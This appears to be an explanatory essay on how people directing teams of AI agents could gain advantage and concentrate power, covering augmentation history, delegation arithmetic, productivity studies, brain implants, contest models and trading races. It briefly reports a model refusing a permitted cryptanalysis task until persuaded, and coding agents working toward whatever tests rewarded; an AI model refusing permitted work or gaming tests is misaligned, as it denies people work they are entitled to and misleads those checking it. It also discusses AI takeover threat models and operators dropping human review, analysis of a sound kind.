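# How people augmented by AI could concentrate power

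## What it means to augment a person with AI, and why it was thought dangerous

Augmentation is the use of information technology to extend what a person can perceive, analyse, decide or do, while the person still sets the goals. The idea is older than the personal computer, and its early advocates presented it as a way to help humanity with its problems. Only later did people worry that it might give a few people a large advantage over everyone else. That has become more realistic now that AI systems carry out long tasks on instruction and one person can direct many of them at once.

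A case from the summer of 2026 shows how AI can augment a person. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher at that AI company, working with its model Claude Mythos Preview, found an attack that roughly halves the key strength of HAWK. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message comes from its stated sender, and was designed to withstand even quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had come through two rounds of expert review over two years. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was no expert in lattice-based cryptography, the field HAWK belongs to. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran computations and sent each other messages. One copy considered the decisive idea and dropped it as infeasible. Another found a way to use it, and the two discussed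 it until both accepted the attack. The researcher mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage fees. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected amount of computation needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

Anthropic was reporting on its own product, but HAWK's designers, who had the most to lose, confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme from the standards process on 29 July, the day after publication (The Hacker News, 2026). No live system used HAWK, and Anthropic had shown the designers the attack in June. Someone with the same agents and different intentions might have found a flaw in a scheme already in use and kept it secret.

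The researcher in this story is an operator, the person or small group that directs AI systems and whose goals those systems serve. Each working copy of the model is an AI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task on someone's behalf. Autonomous AI acts without continuing human direction, and people usually worry that it will pursue goals no human gave it.

Directed agents can be hard to distinguish from autonomous AI, because engineers also call a long unattended run "autonomous". A second experiment in Anthropic's account helps to show the difference. Another researcher asked the model to improve on the best attacks against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model at first declined to try, responding that there was nothing left to find in such a well-studied cipher. After the researcher persuaded it and set the target,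 the agents ran for three days with three more substantive messages, all of which held them to the original goal. When the agents proposed switching to a different cipher, the researcher refused. The researcher contributed almost no cryptography, but this still counts as augmentation because the researcher decided what the work was for and when an easier substitute would not do, even though those decisions were a small share of the labour.

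### How close the partnership can be

People can be linked to computers more or less closely. The loosest link is occasional use of a tool, much like looking up a word. An assistant in constant use is a closer link, and a team of agents under the person's direction is closer still, because the agents carry out the person's plans all day, even when the person isn't watching. The closest link would be a device connected to the brain.

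Programming has moved along most of this scale within a few years. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, recalls in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that early language models finished the line a programmer was typing. Later models wrote a whole function from a description, and then agents could work with a programmer as a pair. Carlini then set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. In two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system. However, the code it generated was slow, and the agents fell back on an existing compiler for one stage. Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests, because the agents would work towards whatever the tests rewarded, even if it was the wrong thing.

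The shift from using AI as an assistant to using it as a team is easiest to see in a one-person business. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes running several agents side by side with only himself to connect them. He copied bug reports from one conversation into another and tried to remember which agent was changing what. From September 2026 he put a coordinating agent in charge of each project, and eventually one more above those, so that he was supervising something organized like a firm. He keeps "taste, direction, money" for himself. In the two weeks after he moved this system to a newer model, his company's code received 5,001 commits, or saved changes. His main product received more commits in those two weeks than in the previous five years combined. This comparison makes the new system look more productive than it was, because Groth used to work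 for a day or more before saving a change, and a count of changes measures activity rather than value.

Until recently it seemed likely that people would at least have to design the firm. Mollick (2026), who teaches management, had expected that humans would need to carefully design how agents work as a group, but concluded in *The Dot and the Swarm* in October 2026 that AI can learn to organise the work as well. If that holds up, being good at managing agents won't keep anyone ahead for long, and the operator will contribute even less beyond choosing the goals.

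"Closeness" is a slightly awkward word for these cases. An operator with a team sees less of each piece of work than a programmer who sits with one assistant. Carlini, who used to look for security holes for a living, was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never personally checked. Large gains also didn't require a brain link, the closest connection of all, since everyone in these cases used a keyboard or something like it.

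### From symbiosis to a "sinister elite"

In 1960 a person could hardly think with a computer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) imagined an officer trying to direct a battle with one. The officer formulates his problem today, sees a programmer tomorrow, and gets twenty feet of paper covered in numbers next week, after the battle is over. Licklider wanted people and computers to work together closely enough for the computer to keep up with a person's thinking. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and machines would do the routine work in between.

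His evidence that this would help was a study of himself. In 1957 he tried to record what he did during his working hours, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he had to compare six experiments that had defined the same quantity in different ways. He spent hours putting the figures into comparable form, after which he could see the answer in seconds. He also admitted that he had chosen problems more by whether the clerical work was feasible than by whether he had the intellectual ability to solve them. This seems more important than the percentage. A machine that takes over the drudgery speeds up the old work and also changes which projects a person will try, as the HAWK researcher's choice of an unfamiliar field suggests.

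Licklider also observed that people give computers a course to follow but give other people a goal, a difference that AI agents have largely removed. He doubted that a company president would want such a partnership except as a hobby, because business moved slowly enough for briefings. A military commander, however, might have only ten minutes for a critical decision. This example is the closest the paper comes to discussing rivalry between users, because the commander's urgency comes from having an enemy. Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He wrote that humans would supply the goals "at least in the early years", and he was ready to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future.

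The engineer Douglas Engelbart turned the idea into a research programme. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report to the US Air Force's research office, defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their purpose, and find solutions. In one example, an architect sketches a building on a screen, and a computer "clerk" calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect then decides what to do about it.

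Engelbart saw the computer as only one part of what needed improving. He counted four means of augmenting people: artifacts, language, methods and training. Because a change in one would change the others, he proposed studying the trained person together with all their equipment and habits. Two people with the same machine can therefore be very unequally augmented. He also recommended pursuing the quickest gains first, starting with computer programming, and using them to obtain the next ones. Engelbart offered this as a sensible research strategy for a society whose problems were growing faster than its ability to handle them, but a competitor could use the same strategy to turn a small lead into a larger one.

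Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, argued in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that technology would probably produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that no one could predict what would happen after that. He first presented the paper as a talk at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Most people who imagined such intelligence were thinking of artificial intelligence. Vinge also described a second route, which he called intelligence amplification, in which better interfaces, networks and human-computer teams might carry people themselves past the human level. He thought this was already happening, mostly unnoticed by the people doing it, and that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test then in existence.

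Vinge expected amplifying human intelligence to be much easier than building a mind from scratch. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems, so adding to humans should take less work than figuring out what humans are and then building that. The argument was reasonable in 1993 but has held up only in part. Engineers trained capable models without first understanding the mind, and today's amplification depends on those models. In the HAWK case, the machine did most of the mathematics. Vinge partly allowed for this, since he expected progress in either approach to help the other, but the two are more closely combined than his contrast suggests.

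Vinge wrote that he had hoped amplification would also prove safer, but he did not find it so. Amplifying individual humans, he wrote, "creates a rather sinister elite". He argued that millions of years of evolution have made humans see competition as deadly, and that amplification raises their abilities without changing that outlook. A creature built from scratch might be much more benign. He also did not believe governments could hold the process back, because each advance in automation is so valuable to whoever has it that a ban would only ensure somebody else got it.

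Vinge himself named one weakness in this argument. Much of the old deadliness may be out of place in a world where losers copy the winners' methods and end up working in the winners' enterprises, so the elite may be rich without being especially sinister. His hope for the newly built mind looks weaker. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the Oxford philosopher Bales (2024), sets out the standard reply that money, resources and technology help with almost any goal, so a system that pursues goals may seek them whatever its origins, even with no inherited taste for combat. Bales himself doubts that AI will seek power without limit. Vinge's essay also listed human extinction among the possible results of superhuman machines, so the comparison gives little reassurance about AI. The part about people holds up better, and it does not really need the evolutionary story, because it requires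 only that some people want to dominate others and that amplification does not change this.

Seventeen years later he put it more mildly in notes for a conference talk (Vinge 2010, in *The Technological Singularity*). He observed that enthusiasts find amplification comforting, since a person who grows smarter along with events might hope to steer through them. Vinge replied that abrupt, extreme amplification would not be especially safe, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but that amplification could also proceed gradually. He did not explain why gradual change would help. Presumably it gives other people time to get the same tools and institutions time to adjust. If so, the danger lies more in the gap between people than in the level any of them reaches. Vinge also paraphrased the writer David Brin's picture of a merged mind, in which the computer supplies processing power and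 the human part supplies desire and aims. This division of labour is much the same as Licklider's, but it is less reassuring in light of Vinge's fear, because he distrusted human desire and aims.

### Power to act and power over people

Whether augmentation is dangerous depends on what kind of power it gives people. Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, from power-over, the ability to get other people to do what they would not otherwise do. Power-over does not always wrong the people subject to it. A basketball coach, for example, decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. Bales calls illegitimate power-over domination, which always has a victim.

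A person can gain power-to without anyone else losing power. In Bales's example, a researcher who develops a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do many things that were impossible before. The patients who recover can also do more, and nobody has come under the researcher's command. The same would be true of an operator who found the cure by directing a thousand agents, however far ahead of other researchers that operator had moved. Seen this way, augmentation is first a gain in power-to. It becomes power over others only through some further step, such as using the new wealth to buy obedience or shutting others out of a resource they need.

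Power concentration is a shift in which fewer people, under fewer checks, decide matters that affect many. The number of people matters here because humanity can keep its influence while most people lose theirs. One of Bales's measures of disempowerment, for example, is whether humans still influence the course of civilisation. They would under a single human dictator, even though almost everyone would have lost their say. At the extreme, power concentration becomes human takeover, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize a country or the world. This differs from AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for their own goals.

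## How a person and AI systems work together, and what limits the pair

Most people who direct AI agents go through the same cycle, whatever the work. The operator decides what they want and tells the agents what to use, what to leave alone and what counts as finished. The agents then work, often several in parallel on different tasks, while the operator does something else. When a result comes back, the operator checks it and either corrects it or sends the agents off again. Once the result is good enough, the operator acts on it, for example by releasing code the agents wrote. Every stage except the agents' work takes up the operator's time, so the operator's gain depends heavily on how long it takes to explain a task and check the result.

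### The arithmetic of delegation

A small model shows how these times combine. Suppose a task would take the operator *h* hours unaided. Specifying it for an agent takes *s* hours, checking the result takes *v* hours, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If the operator throws away failed attempts and tries again, one success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. The expected operator time is then (*s* + *v*)/*p*, and the operator's output rises by a factor of

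*hp*/(*s* + *v*).

Suppose an operator delegates an eight-hour task to agents that succeed half the time, and needs half an hour to specify the task and an hour and a half to check the result. Each attempt takes two hours of the operator's time and a success takes two attempts on average, so the operator spends four hours instead of eight, a factor of 2. Cutting the check to half an hour would raise the factor to 4, and so would keeping the original check but using a model that never failed. With the original check, if agents succeeded less than a quarter of the time, the operator would do better to work alone.

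The formula does not include the number of agents. If each attempt takes an agent four hours and the operator two, one round takes six hours. Three tasks in rotation then fill the operator's day, and a fourth has to wait. Extra agents help only if they raise *p* or lower *v*. The HAWK agents did some of this by arguing with each other, and Carlini's tests had a similar effect.

Some work is quick to check. Anyone can run a claimed attack on a scaled-down cipher and see whether it recovers the key. Advice on a merger or a reading of a rival's intentions has no similar test, and checking it properly may take nearly as long as doing the analysis. I would therefore expect AI to augment people very unevenly across fields, even if it were equally good at everything.

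The formula assumes that the operator catches every failure and restarts the task each time. It also treats attempts as independent, although a task that is beyond the model will fail every time, and it counts the agents' computing as free. The assumption about catching failures matters most. If the check catches only four failures in five, one in six of the results that the operator accepts in this example is wrong. An operator who stops checking can hand out sixteen tasks in an eight-hour day, while a careful one would finish two. About eight of the sixteen results will be right, but the operator won't know which eight. Operators whose rivals have stopped checking have a reason to do the same, giving up control to work faster.

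### What OpenAI and two studies of programmers measured

The most detailed figures from inside an AI company come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). In it, the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight-hour workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours of agent time, or roughly one agent per person running around the clock. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

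Usage varied widely around that average. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used more than $600 a day of inference (the computing needed to run a trained model), while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, took this to mean that a few people are comfortable directing many agents while most use them sparingly. Differences between jobs could also explain part of the variation, since OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects.

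Kahn also wrote that the agents produce "more than three days of research output" for each human day, but OpenAI measured how long agents ran, not how much research they produced. An agent can run for a long time without producing anything useful.

The figures on interventions are more informative about the working cycle. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and sorted tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still involved at least one human intervention. Operators evidently sometimes step in and rescue a failing attempt, whereas the simple model assumes they always discard it. Rescuing an attempt usually takes less work than starting again, but somebody has to notice that the agent is going wrong. The figures leave out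 tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which may include some of the hardest research.

OpenAI acknowledges that none of this measures research progress directly. Agent hours and spending are inputs. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025. To improve a model, someone has to think of an improvement, build a way to test it, run it at scale and fit it into the main model, and a failure at any step can hold up the rest. As agents take over the easier steps, the remaining ones make up more of the researchers' work. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents did.

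Looking at the models the research produces does not show how much AI sped it up either. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that one would have to separate AI's contribution from that of human researchers and of the computing power used in training. The improvement is also visible only once a model has it. OpenAI's impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" its research may well be correct, but the 3.1 is not an estimate of how much they accelerate it.

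In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

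It is less certain how much of this increase AI caused. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and estimated that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so it may or may not have come from AI. Developers' output rose only about 12 per cent when they started using the tools, and rose further as they kept using them. Spending per developer on the main tool rose about twentyfold in nine months, while pull requests rose by a factor of about 1.7.

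The reviewers could not keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the company moved much of the checking to software. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that a human approved without a comment stayed at about half.

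In terms of the formula, the company lowered *v* partly by having people check less. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But someone has to notice a fault before undoing it, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects and long-term maintenance problems. The study does not establish whether the automated reviewers were as good as the people they replaced. A company that looked only at its count of merged changes would not have noticed that people were checking less.

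*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in code from 224 organisations, human review tended to fall as signs of AI automation increased. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", fewer than 30 per cent of pull requests had a human review, against about 80 per cent of pull requests without detectable AI. However, the fleet operators already had less review in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, when their rate was about 50 per cent. The general gap between AI and non-AI pull requests was smaller, and it disappeared when contributors were weighted differently.

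In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) came closer to measuring finished products. They followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and matched each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but put out only 1.3 times as many releases.

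Their explanation is that human work at later stages holds the gains back. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25. It measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a value below 1 means that the two work mostly as complements. If, for illustration, the two inputs carry equal weight at some stage of production, doubling the AI input while human effort stays the same raises output by about 21 per cent. Unlimited AI input would raise it by only about 26 per cent. The estimate covers tools and working habits up to spring 2026, and the ceiling would rise if AI took over the later stages as well.

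More of the gain was lost once the software reached the public. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet. Many of these losses occur where other people have to review, install or want the software, so an operator who needs nobody's approval, such as an investor trading their own money, may keep more of the gain than a software company does.

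Some people also fall below the break-even point. He and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced open-source programmers were 19 per cent slower when they used AI tools from early 2025. At the company they studied, the gain on code projects begun before 2022 was too small to distinguish from zero. Old code may take longer to explain to an agent and to check.

### Whether the person still adds anything

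If people are the bottleneck, the work might go better without them, and chess players were among the first to test this. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which both players could consult a computer. In 1998 he drew such a match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams with grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine could matter more than the strength of the player.

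Chess programs eventually improved so much that a person who overruled them was usually making a mistake. Correspondence players are still allowed to use engines, but nearly all top-level games end in draws, which leaves little room for a person's contribution to show. Chess is an easy case for machines because the rules are fixed and everyone agrees on what winning means, but it shows that skill in working with a machine can lose its value within a few years.

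Outside chess, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone. The studies were published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to The Living Library. The combinations did worse at making decisions but had better results when creating content. They were also more likely to succeed where people alone outperformed the AI, according to MIT Sloan.

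This comparison sets a demanding standard, because a person can gain a great deal from AI and still do worse than the AI would have done alone. To do better than either would alone, the person has to know when to trust the AI and when to overrule it, which is difficult for someone who is worse at the task. The experiments predate today's agents, but knowing when to overrule an AI probably gets harder as the AI improves.

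People can still contribute when their mistakes differ from the machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a comparison of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI systems made from over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the errors of people and AI partly cancelled out. Adding one AI model to a group of people helped, and so did adding a person to a group of models. These groups combined separate answers, whereas in the usual working cycle an operator reads an agent's finished answer. The operator has then already seen the problem the agent's way, and may repeat its mistake. To get the benefit of a second opinion, the operator would presumably have to form one before reading the agent's answer.

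OpenAI's interventions suggest that people still contribute to longer research tasks in 2026, too. This evidence is limited because nobody ran the same tasks without the interventions to see how many would have failed.

All these comparisons concern the quality of the work. In chess the goal is always to win the game, so a person who plays no better than the program has nothing to add. An operator of AI agents also chooses what goals the agents pursue. Even an operator who makes no difference to the quality of the work still receives the results, as long as the agents keep serving the operator's goals. An operator who approves whatever the AI proposes has given up much of the choice over goals, even if they are still formally in charge.

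### Whether a closer link to the brain would help

Some people think the main limit is how slowly a person types. Elon Musk said in 2018 that the purpose of his brain-implant company Neuralink was to let people live in symbiosis with AI through a high-bandwidth connection. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said. If he is right, a person with an implant could direct AI much faster than a person without one.

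Brain-computer interfaces record brain activity and translate it into commands or words. In 2026 they help some people with paralysis communicate. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. The implant turned his attempts to speak into text at an average of 56 words a minute, and in formal tests it got more than 99 per cent of words right. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes another implant, which let a participant type 22 words a minute by attempting to move his fingers.

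Neuralink had 21 participants in its trials by January 2026, according to Reuters. The company reported that several could control a cursor faster than the 8 to 10 bits per second typical of an able-bodied person with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Another interface, Brainfingers, reached less than half a bit per second in the *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*.

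*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) argues that a faster connection would make little difference because people are slow. It estimates how many different actions a person could choose between in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the result. A skilled typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The table compares this with other channels. The figures for the two text implants are also calculated at one bit per character, with five characters to a word.

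| Channel | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfingers, pointing | 0.3–0.5 | *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* |
| Implant, attempted typing | about 1.8 | Calculated from Scientific American |
| Implant, attempted speech | about 4.7 | Calculated from *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* |
| Neuralink, cursor | over 10 for one participant | Tesla North |
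| Skilled typing | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Listening to English | about 13 | Zheng and Meister |
| Reading English | 28–45 | Zheng and Meister |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 | Zheng and Meister |

These figures are only roughly comparable because researchers calculate them differently. An ordinary mouse reached about 5 to 6 bits per second in the Brainfingers test, well below Neuralink's figure for a mouse. "Ten bits per second" is also only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since Zheng and Meister's examples range from about 5 to 50.

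People seem to be limited by how fast they think, rather than by how fast their fingers move. Zheng and Meister give the example of solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at roughly 12 bits per second. He needed a similar time to make the moves. If his hands were what limited him, looking should have been much faster than moving. Zheng and Meister call the feeling of having far more to say than one can express "the Musk illusion", because a person could think any of a thousand things in the next second but thinks them one at a time.

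Other specialists mostly accept the point about conscious thought. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get around the limit. Britton Sauerbrei, quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking might show much higher rates. That is a fair objection to using the number to describe the whole brain, but it matters less for directing agents, since an operator's goals and judgements are mostly conscious.

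A brain implant can evidently carry more information than a person can choose to send. Paradromics, which makes such implants, advertises more than 200 bits per second for its device in *Think Fast*, on a benchmark the company introduced itself. But Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, written for the same company, notes that human perception and behaviour stay below 50 bits per second.

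In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains that more electrodes pick up more brain activity, including words that a person is reading silently, imagining or deliberately holding back, but the person still has to select what to express and confirm it. Good prediction can reduce the number of selections, so Jiang expects real gains at first and smaller ones later. He leaves open whether the brain contains a faster stream of plans that natural behaviour doesn't reveal. He also sets aside whether an implant could one day write knowledge directly into the brain, which would help an operator more than faster typing.

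For now, giving instructions is seldom the difficult part. A fast typist can write 3,600 words in half an hour, which is enough for most tasks. Taking in the results is much harder. Carlini's compiler is 100,000 lines long. At 40 characters a line and the reading speeds in the table, a person would need 25 to 40 hours to read it once, without stopping to consider whether it was correct. An implant that moved a cursor faster would not reduce that time. An operator can save time by looking at less of the work, such as only the test results or another agent's summary, and then accept the whole program with a single yes.

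## How faster analysis and pattern-finding gives an advantage over rivals

An operator who doubles their output may still lose to a rival who triples theirs. The value of augmentation in a rivalry depends on what the other side can do and on how much the contest rewards a small advantage.

Better analysis can help someone win in three ways. They may see something their rivals have missed, such as a retailer's car parks emptying weeks before it reports poor sales. They may see something shortly before everyone else does. Or they may search through more options before choosing one. If each idea has a 1 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, someone who can try a hundred has a 63 per cent chance that at least one works. This kind of search contributed a lot to the HAWK attack, because one agent returned to an idea that another had dropped.

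Some gains from analysis leave no one worse off, as when better weather forecasts help all farmers lose fewer crops. Other gains are positional, meaning that they come from being ahead of rivals and vanish if everyone improves equally. A lawyer whose software finds a precedent that the other side missed has a positional advantage until the other side buys the same software. The same work often brings both kinds of gain. When companies race to find a new drug, only the first gets the patent, but patients get the drug whichever company wins.

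### When a small edge decides the outcome

Economists model rivalries with a contest function, a formula that turns each side's strength into its chance of winning. In the most common version, if A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, A wins with probability

*a*ʳ/(*a*ʳ + *b*ʳ).

Strength can mean money, working hours or anything else that helps a side win. The exponent *r* measures how much a small advantage in strength raises the chance of winning. If A is 20 per cent stronger than B, A wins about 55 per cent of the time when *r* is 1, 71 per cent when it is 5, and 97 per cent when it is 20.

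*Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, describes a derivation of the formula in which each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a random amount of luck, and the better performance wins. If luck follows one particular distribution, the chance of winning is exactly the one above, and *r* is high when luck varies little. At *r* = 0, strength doesn't affect the chance of winning. As *r* grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win, however small its lead. The same 20 per cent edge can therefore be nearly worthless in a field where *r* is low and decisive in one where it is high.

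The formula also applies to more than two rivals. In a contest among a hundred competitors for one prize, 99 might be equally strong and one 20 per cent stronger. At *r* = 1, the strongest has a 1.2 per cent chance of winning, barely better than each of the others. At *r* = 20, its chance is 28 per cent.

Suppose both sides get an AI system that triples their strength. A's chance becomes (3*a*)ʳ/((3*a*)ʳ + (3*b*)ʳ). The 3ʳ cancels, so the chance stays the same. Both sides have paid for the system and neither has gained an advantage, but neither can safely do without it. If two equal sides compete at *r* = 5 and only one triples its strength, the other's chance falls from 50 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

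AI's effect cancels out only if it multiplies both strengths by the same number. If AI instead added 100 to each, raising them from 12 and 10 to 112 and 110, A's chance at *r* = 20 would fall from 97 to 59 per cent, because A would be less than 2 per cent ahead. Jia and colleagues also discuss contests that depend on the difference between the two strengths rather than their ratio. In those contests, tripling both strengths triples the difference, which helps whoever was already ahead.

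In some contests, such as a race for a patent, there may be no winner. Jia and colleagues represent this by adding a constant to the bottom of the fraction. With strengths of 12 and 10, a constant of 10 and *r* = 1, A wins about 38 per cent of the time, B wins 31 per cent, and nobody wins the remaining 31 per cent. If both sides become ten times stronger, A's chance rises to 52 per cent and B's to 43 per cent, while the chance of no winner falls to 4 per cent. A is still 1.2 times as likely to win as B, but the people waiting for the invention are much more likely to get it.

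These examples treat strength as fixed, but real rivals choose how hard to try. Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer or smaller combatants often gain ground on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the fight. The richer side increases its lead only when the contest is decisive enough. A well-equipped operator may therefore gain less than expected from their equipment if the contest is less decisive (low *r*) and the other side has little else to spend its effort on.

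### Races on the stock exchange

Trading provides some of the best measurements of what an analytical edge is worth, because exchanges record orders to the millionth of a second and traders' gains are counted in money.

Latency arbitrage is the clearest case of profiting from seeing something sooner. When a share's price moves on one exchange, offers at the old price remain on other exchanges for an instant, and the fastest trader can take them before their owners cancel. Ordinary market data show only successful orders. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (2021), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill also obtained the failed orders from the London Stock Exchange, so they could see who lost each race. Their data cover the FTSE 350, an index of the 350 largest companies on the British market, in autumn 2015. The sample contains 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days, according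 to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

Aquilina and colleagues counted an average of 537 races a day in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies, or about one a minute. These races accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and six firms won 82 per cent of the races. An average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

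Much of this money comes from slower traders. Firms outside the top six posted about 58 per cent of the offers taken in races, but took only about 20 per cent of them. Anyone who posts offers has to charge a little extra to cover these losses, so ordinary investors pay as well. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent.

In the contest function, *r* is extremely high here, since a lead of a few microseconds is usually enough to win. In about 4 per cent of races, though, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's but was processed first because of random delays in the exchange's computers. Whoever writes the rules of a contest can partly decide how much an edge is worth. Speed is so decisive here because the exchange's rules have its computers process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. If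 an exchange instead collected orders for a short interval and handled them as a batch, arriving a microsecond earlier would rarely matter.

Even when all traders got faster, each race still had a winner and losers. Within about a decade, traders went from measuring their speed in thousandths of a second to measuring it in millionths and even billionths, as firms paid for microwave links and for space next to the exchanges.

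The $5 billion figure is extrapolated from one exchange in 2015, and the winning traders used fast, specialised programs that have little in common with today's AI agents. An agent that thinks for several minutes can't win a race that lasts microseconds. It would have to find an opportunity that other traders won't notice for hours or days.

A trading firm can make large profits from predictions that are right only slightly more than half the time. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying that his firm was right 50.75 per cent of the time and that this was enough to make billions. At that rate, a trader who makes 10,000 independent, equal bets at even money will come out ahead about 93 per cent of the time. After 100,000 bets, a profit is almost certain. This favours operators whose AI agents can find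 and place many small bets. A general or a party leader makes only a few large decisions a year, so they can't count on luck averaging out in this way.

### Who loses when only some investors can see

Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over car parks and count the cars to see how his shops were doing. From 2011, RS Metrics sold investors similar counts taken from satellite images. *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (Katona, Painter and colleagues, 2025) studied 44 large American retailers that the company covered between 2011 and 2017, using 4.7 million daily observations of individual shops. Access cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, plus the cost of processing the data, so the typical customers were hedge funds.

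The images helped to predict how retailers would perform. If a retailer's car parks had been unusually empty during a quarter, its shares did nearly 3 per cent worse than the market in the three days around its earnings report, after accounting for the cost of borrowing them. If the car parks had been unusually full, the shares did 1.6 per cent better. Short sellers can profit from a fall by selling borrowed shares and buying them back later at a lower price. Katona and colleagues found that the number of borrowed shares rose substantially in the five trading days before bad reports, while individual investors were, on balance, buying shares in the same companies.

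To test whether the satellites were responsible, Katona and colleagues compared these retailers with similar ones that had no satellite coverage, before and after coverage began. Short sellers got better at anticipating bad news about the covered retailers, while individual investors' purchases became a worse guide to what was coming. Trading in those shares also became more expensive around earnings reports, as expected when dealers fear that the other party knows more than they do. Individual investors lost ground, even if they were as skilled as before, because some of the people they traded with had more information.

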